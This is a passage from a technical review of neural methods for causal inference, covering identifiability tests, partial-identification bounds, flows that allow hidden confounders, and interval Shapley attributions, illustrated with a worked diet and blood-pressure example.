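One could count the hidden cause $H$ as a separate contributor. In model C, the adding network's output is $3.25H+V_1+V_2$, so $H$ contributes 94% of the variance, $X_1$'s own noise 1% and $X_2$'s own noise 5%. But the data do not determine this split. Even if the analyst knows that there is no arrow between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that the only hidden variable is Gaussian with linear effects, $H$'s share can be anything from 90% to 98%. A flow that assumes independent noise and the order $X_1$, $X_2$ attributes 90% to $X_1$, though most of that comes from $H$.

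### Why a flexible network does not learn causal effects

Xia and colleagues' neural causal model allows for hidden causes. A separate feedforward network computes each variable from its direct causes and from noise variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. Two variables that use the same noise variable have a hidden common cause.

These models can represent any SCM with discrete variables because each variable is a deterministic function of its causes once the noise is fixed. A binary effect of a binary cause can follow only four such functions: always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite. A network can divide the noise's range, from 0 to 1, into pieces of the right lengths and apply one function in each.

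The same flexibility lets the networks represent wrong models that fit the data perfectly, so training can't distinguish them from the true one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that such wrong models exist for almost every SCM and that knowing the effects of all interventions almost never determines all counterfactuals.

Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure. Of every 256 people, 144 eat a lot of vegetables, and 54 of these have high blood pressure. Of the other 112, 78 have high blood pressure. The following four neural models all fit these numbers exactly but disagree about what would happen if everyone ate a lot of vegetables:

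| Model | Share with high blood pressure if everyone had the diet |
|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden cause | 37.5% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden cause, lowest value | 21.1% |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden cause, highest value | 64.8% |

In the SCM that generated the data, the share is 46.9%. Since 51.6% have high blood pressure now, an analyst could conclude that the diet helps, does nothing or does harm, depending on which of these models they use.

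### How a causal graph restricts the models

If the causal graph is known, its arrows determine which variables each network receives. The graph also determines which variables may share noise, with one shared noise variable for each maximal group in which every pair has a hidden common cause. Xia and colleagues prove that models restricted in this way can still reproduce the effects of every intervention in the true SCM, and that an effect is identifiable among these models exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with the same graph.

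In the diet example, an arrow from diet to blood pressure rules out the reversed model. If a hidden cause is possible, the other three remain. The data do show what happens to people who already have the diet, 54 of whom have high blood pressure. The other 112 do not have the diet, and anywhere from none to all of them might have high blood pressure if they did. The share must therefore lie between $54/256=21.1\%$ and $166/256=64.8\%$. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, state the general formula for two binary variables:

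$$P(x,y)\;\le\;P(y\mid do(x))\;\le\;P(x,y)+P(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the other value of the cause. Working out such limits when the exact effect is not identifiable is known as partial identification. The interval is finite here because each unknown outcome is either 0 or 1. In the Gaussian example the outcomes have no limits, so neither does the effect.

Recording another variable can reduce the interval to a point. Suppose that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium intake, and that the hidden cause of diet and blood pressure does not directly affect sodium intake. The data then determine how diet changes sodium intake, which is high in 25% of people with the diet. We can also find how sodium intake changes blood pressure by comparing people with the same diet and averaging over the diets. If everyone had a low sodium intake, 37.5% of people would have high blood pressure, and if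 everyone had a high intake, 75% would. If everyone followed the diet, the share would be $0.75\cdot37.5\%+0.25\cdot75\%=46.9\%$, which is the true value.

If the class of models is too narrow, an effect can look identifiable when it is not. All the models without hidden causes that fit the diet data misleadingly agree on 37.5%. Xia and colleagues also construct a class that allows hidden causes but combines a binary cause with its noise only by XOR. All the models in this class that fit the data agree on the effect, yet they can all be wrong if the cause has no effect. Causal normalizing flows carry a similar risk because they assume independent noise.

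### Testing identifiability with two models

Xia and colleagues test identifiability by training two neural causal models with the same graph on the same data. Both must fit the data, but one makes the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If the two effects are equal, all models with that graph that fit the data must give the same effect, so it is identifiable. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test is always right.

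In practice, the training objective combines the fit to the data with a term that rewards a larger or smaller effect. The weight of this term falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so the fit matters more and more. The maximized and minimized effects never become exactly equal, so the test treats an effect as identifiable if the gap between them is reliably below a small threshold.

They tested this on eight graphs with binary variables, using 20 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases for each graph. The effect was identifiable in four of the graphs, including one like the sodium example, and unidentifiable in the other four, including one like the original diet example. For the identifiable effects, the gap shrank slowly towards 0, and most gaps were below 0.03 after 3,000 passes through the data. For the unidentifiable effects, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. The test classified these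 effects with high accuracy throughout training and made no errors on two of the four graphs.

A further experiment estimated the effects in the identifiable graphs. The neural causal model was about as accurate as a specialized estimator. A generative model that did not use the graph also fitted the data better as the sample grew, but it learned the correct effect only in the one graph where observing the cause and setting it give the same result.

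These results show that the test can work on small graphs, but a threshold cannot distinguish a very narrow interval from imperfect training. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the data affect the estimated effect. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) extends the approach to counterfactuals and also checks whether each counterfactual is identifiable before estimating it.

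Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) propose a different test in *Computational Identifiability*. They draw many SCMs from an assumed distribution and search for an estimator that falls within a chosen tolerance of the true effect with high probability. This can answer practical questions about small samples, but the answer depends on the assumed distribution. If that distribution puts $b$ between 1.9 and 2.1 in 95% of cases, a constant guess of 3 for the effect of $X_1$ is within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. The effect then counts as identifiable at this tolerance, even though the guess doesn't use the data.

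### Estimating the ends of the interval

When an effect is not identifiable, the largest and smallest effects among the models that fit are still informative. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (Zhu, Amruth and colleagues, 2026) improves the accuracy of these bounds. Its training objective combines a measure of misfit with a weighted causal effect. A large weight produces a more extreme effect at the expense of fit, which makes the interval too wide, while a very small weight makes training unreliable.

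They therefore train models at four moderate weights for each end of the interval and extend a straight line through the results to a weight of 0. For example, if weights of 0.01 and 0.02 gave lower ends of $-0.45$ and $-0.47$, the line would reach $-0.43$ at 0. They prove that the effect changes linearly at small weights if the best models change smoothly. The line then gives the true end of the interval if training also finds the best model at each weight, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

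In one simulated example, the true interval was $[-0.427,\,0.361]$. The extended lines gave $[-0.430,\,0.363]$, while the trained models without the extension gave about $[-0.450,\,0.388]$. Across four kinds of simulated problem with ten datasets each, the mean error at each end of the interval was between 0.010 and 0.032. Two earlier neural methods had mean errors between 0.037 and 0.191.

Autobounds, a method that solves the optimization problem without neural networks, was exact on two of the four problems. On the hardest one, it stopped before converging, with errors of 0.14 and 0.17, compared with about 0.02 for the neural method. However, its intervals there were too wide, so they still contained every possible effect, whereas a neural estimate can be slightly too narrow and exclude the true effect.

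Bellot and Dhir train one transformer to use across datasets instead of training new models for each. They generate many random SCMs, simulate a dataset from each, and train the transformer to predict the causal quantity from the dataset. Given new data, the transformer returns a probability distribution over the quantity's possible values, and the range of this distribution estimates the interval.

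For this to work, the random SCMs must include every kind of model that could have produced the data. With discrete variables, a hidden variable with finitely many values is enough. If a binary $X$ affects a binary $Y$ and they share a hidden cause, that cause needs only eight values, one for each pairing of a value of $X$ with one of the four functions from $X$ to $Y$.

On pairs of binary variables, the transformer's intervals had 99% to 100% coverage. With 10 cases per dataset, their mean width was 0.70, compared with 0.92 for an existing sampling method, and with 400 cases both had a mean width of 0.63. The transformer took 4 to 25 milliseconds, and the sampling method took more than a second. Two variables are the easiest case, since an exact formula already exists. The most probable value within an interval is also no more trustworthy than the others, because even with unlimited data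 it depends on how Bellot and Dhir generated the random SCMs.

### Flows that allow hidden causes

Flows can also represent hidden causes if they allow dependent noise, but they then need more information to determine the effect. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) requires no extra variable. The analyst assumes a correlation $\rho$ between the two noise variables, and the flow gives one average effect for each $\rho$. In the running example, the effect of $X_1$ on the output is

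$$3-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

If an analyst can justify a correlation $\rho$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the effect lies between 2.42 and 3.58. The justification has to come from outside the data, because every value of $\rho$ fits the data equally well.

*Flow IV* (2025) uses an instrument that affects $X_2$ only through $X_1$. One flow connects the observed variables to their noise, and a second models how the noise variables depend on each other. In a linear model, the instrument determines $b$. If raising the instrument by 1 raises both $X_1$ and $X_2$ by 0.5, then $b=1$ and the effect of $X_1$ on the output is 2. An instrument is not enough if the mechanisms can have any form, and Xia and colleagues include the instrument graph among the unidentifiable graphs in their experiments. *Flow IV* also assumes invertible mechanisms.

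*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) combines causal normalizing flows with variational inference, a technique for fitting models with hidden variables. The analyst must supply the causal graph, including the hidden causes. A single trained model then gives the right answer for every effect identifiable by Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving effects from a graph. For some other effects, the model needs proxies, observed variables that carry information about the hidden cause.

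A calculation for the running example shows how proxies can help. Suppose that two proxies, $W$ and $Z$, each equal the hidden variable $H$ plus independent noise, and that all relations are linear. The covariance of $W$ and $Z$ is then the variance of $H$, say $8/9$. If the covariance of $X_1$ and $W$ is also $8/9$, then $H$ enters $X_1$ with a coefficient of 1. Let $g$ be the direct effect of $H$ on $X_2$. If the covariance of $X_2$ and $W$ is 2, we have two equations:

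$$\tfrac89(b+g)=2,\qquad b+\tfrac89\,g=2 .$$

The first comes from the covariance of $X_2$ and $W$ and the second from the covariance of the two inputs. The only solution is $b=0$ and $g=2.25$, which is model C. With $W$ alone, the variance of $H$ would be unknown and $b$ would remain undetermined.

Almodóvar and colleagues report that *DeCaFlow* outperforms existing methods, including on a dataset with three hidden causes and hundreds of causal questions. They also prove that a counterfactual is identifiable whenever the corresponding intervention is. The version of model A with the flipping sign shows that this cannot hold for all SCMs, so the result depends on restricting the mechanisms. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) points out that *DeCaFlow* is also limited to certain types of variables, such as continuous treatments.

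Experimental data are another source of information. Ilse, Forré and colleagues show that a single hidden cause can replace any number of hidden causes shared by a treatment and its outcome, without changing the observational distribution or the effects of interventions. They fit flows to this simpler model using both observational and experimental data.

*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) introduces "deconfounding flows". Despite their name, these correct only for common causes that the analyst has recorded, and they assume that there are no hidden ones.

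### Certifying that the remaining models agree

An analyst who can run experiments does not have to find the true model if the remaining candidates agree on the interventions of interest. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidates that fit the observations. They choose an intervention on which two candidates disagree, usually the lowest-cost one, carry it out on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was in the original set, the remaining candidates then predict the results of all those interventions correctly.

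Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three coloured digits, in which each digit's colour was tied to its size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. The unknown system in this application is the network, whereas in causal attribution it is the process that generates the inputs.

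The certificate can be wrong if the true model is missing from the candidates. Suppose an analyst considers only models A and B, but model C is true. An experiment on $X_1$ rules out A, so the analyst keeps B, which predicts a mean output of 1.4 under $do(X_2=1)$ instead of the true 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues found a similar failure when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates but missed the rest.

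### Attributions reported as intervals

The diet data can show what an interval attribution would look like. Suppose a network receives diet and blood pressure, each coded as 0 or 1, and adds them. For a person with the diet and high blood pressure, the output is 2 and the mean output is 1.08, so the two do-Shapley values must add up to 0.92. If $q$ is the share of people who would have high blood pressure if everyone had the diet, diet gets $(q+0.36)/2$ and blood pressure gets the rest:

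| Assumptions, with an arrow from diet to blood pressure | Diet | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| A hidden cause is possible | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.64 |
| The same, and the diet never causes high blood pressure | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| A hidden cause is possible, but sodium intake identifies the effect | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The intervals are linked because the values must add up to 0.92. If diet gets 0.50, blood pressure gets 0.42. In the second row, either input could therefore rank first. Assuming that the diet never causes high blood pressure limits $q$ to at most 51.6%, which is enough to rank blood pressure first but not to determine either value. This ranking is correct, but partly by luck, because the assumption is false. In the SCM that generated the data, the diet would cause high blood pressure in 28% of people.

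With more inputs, an analyst would have to maximize and minimize the attribution itself. Combining the highest and lowest score of each coalition could give an interval that is too wide, because there may be no single model that produces all these extremes. Zhu and colleagues state that their method can bound any causal quantity, so in principle a do-Shapley value could replace the treatment effect in their objective. Their experiments bound only treatment effects, and those of Bellot and Dhir bound only the probabilities of outcomes. Neither paper reports an interval attribution for the inputs of a trained network.
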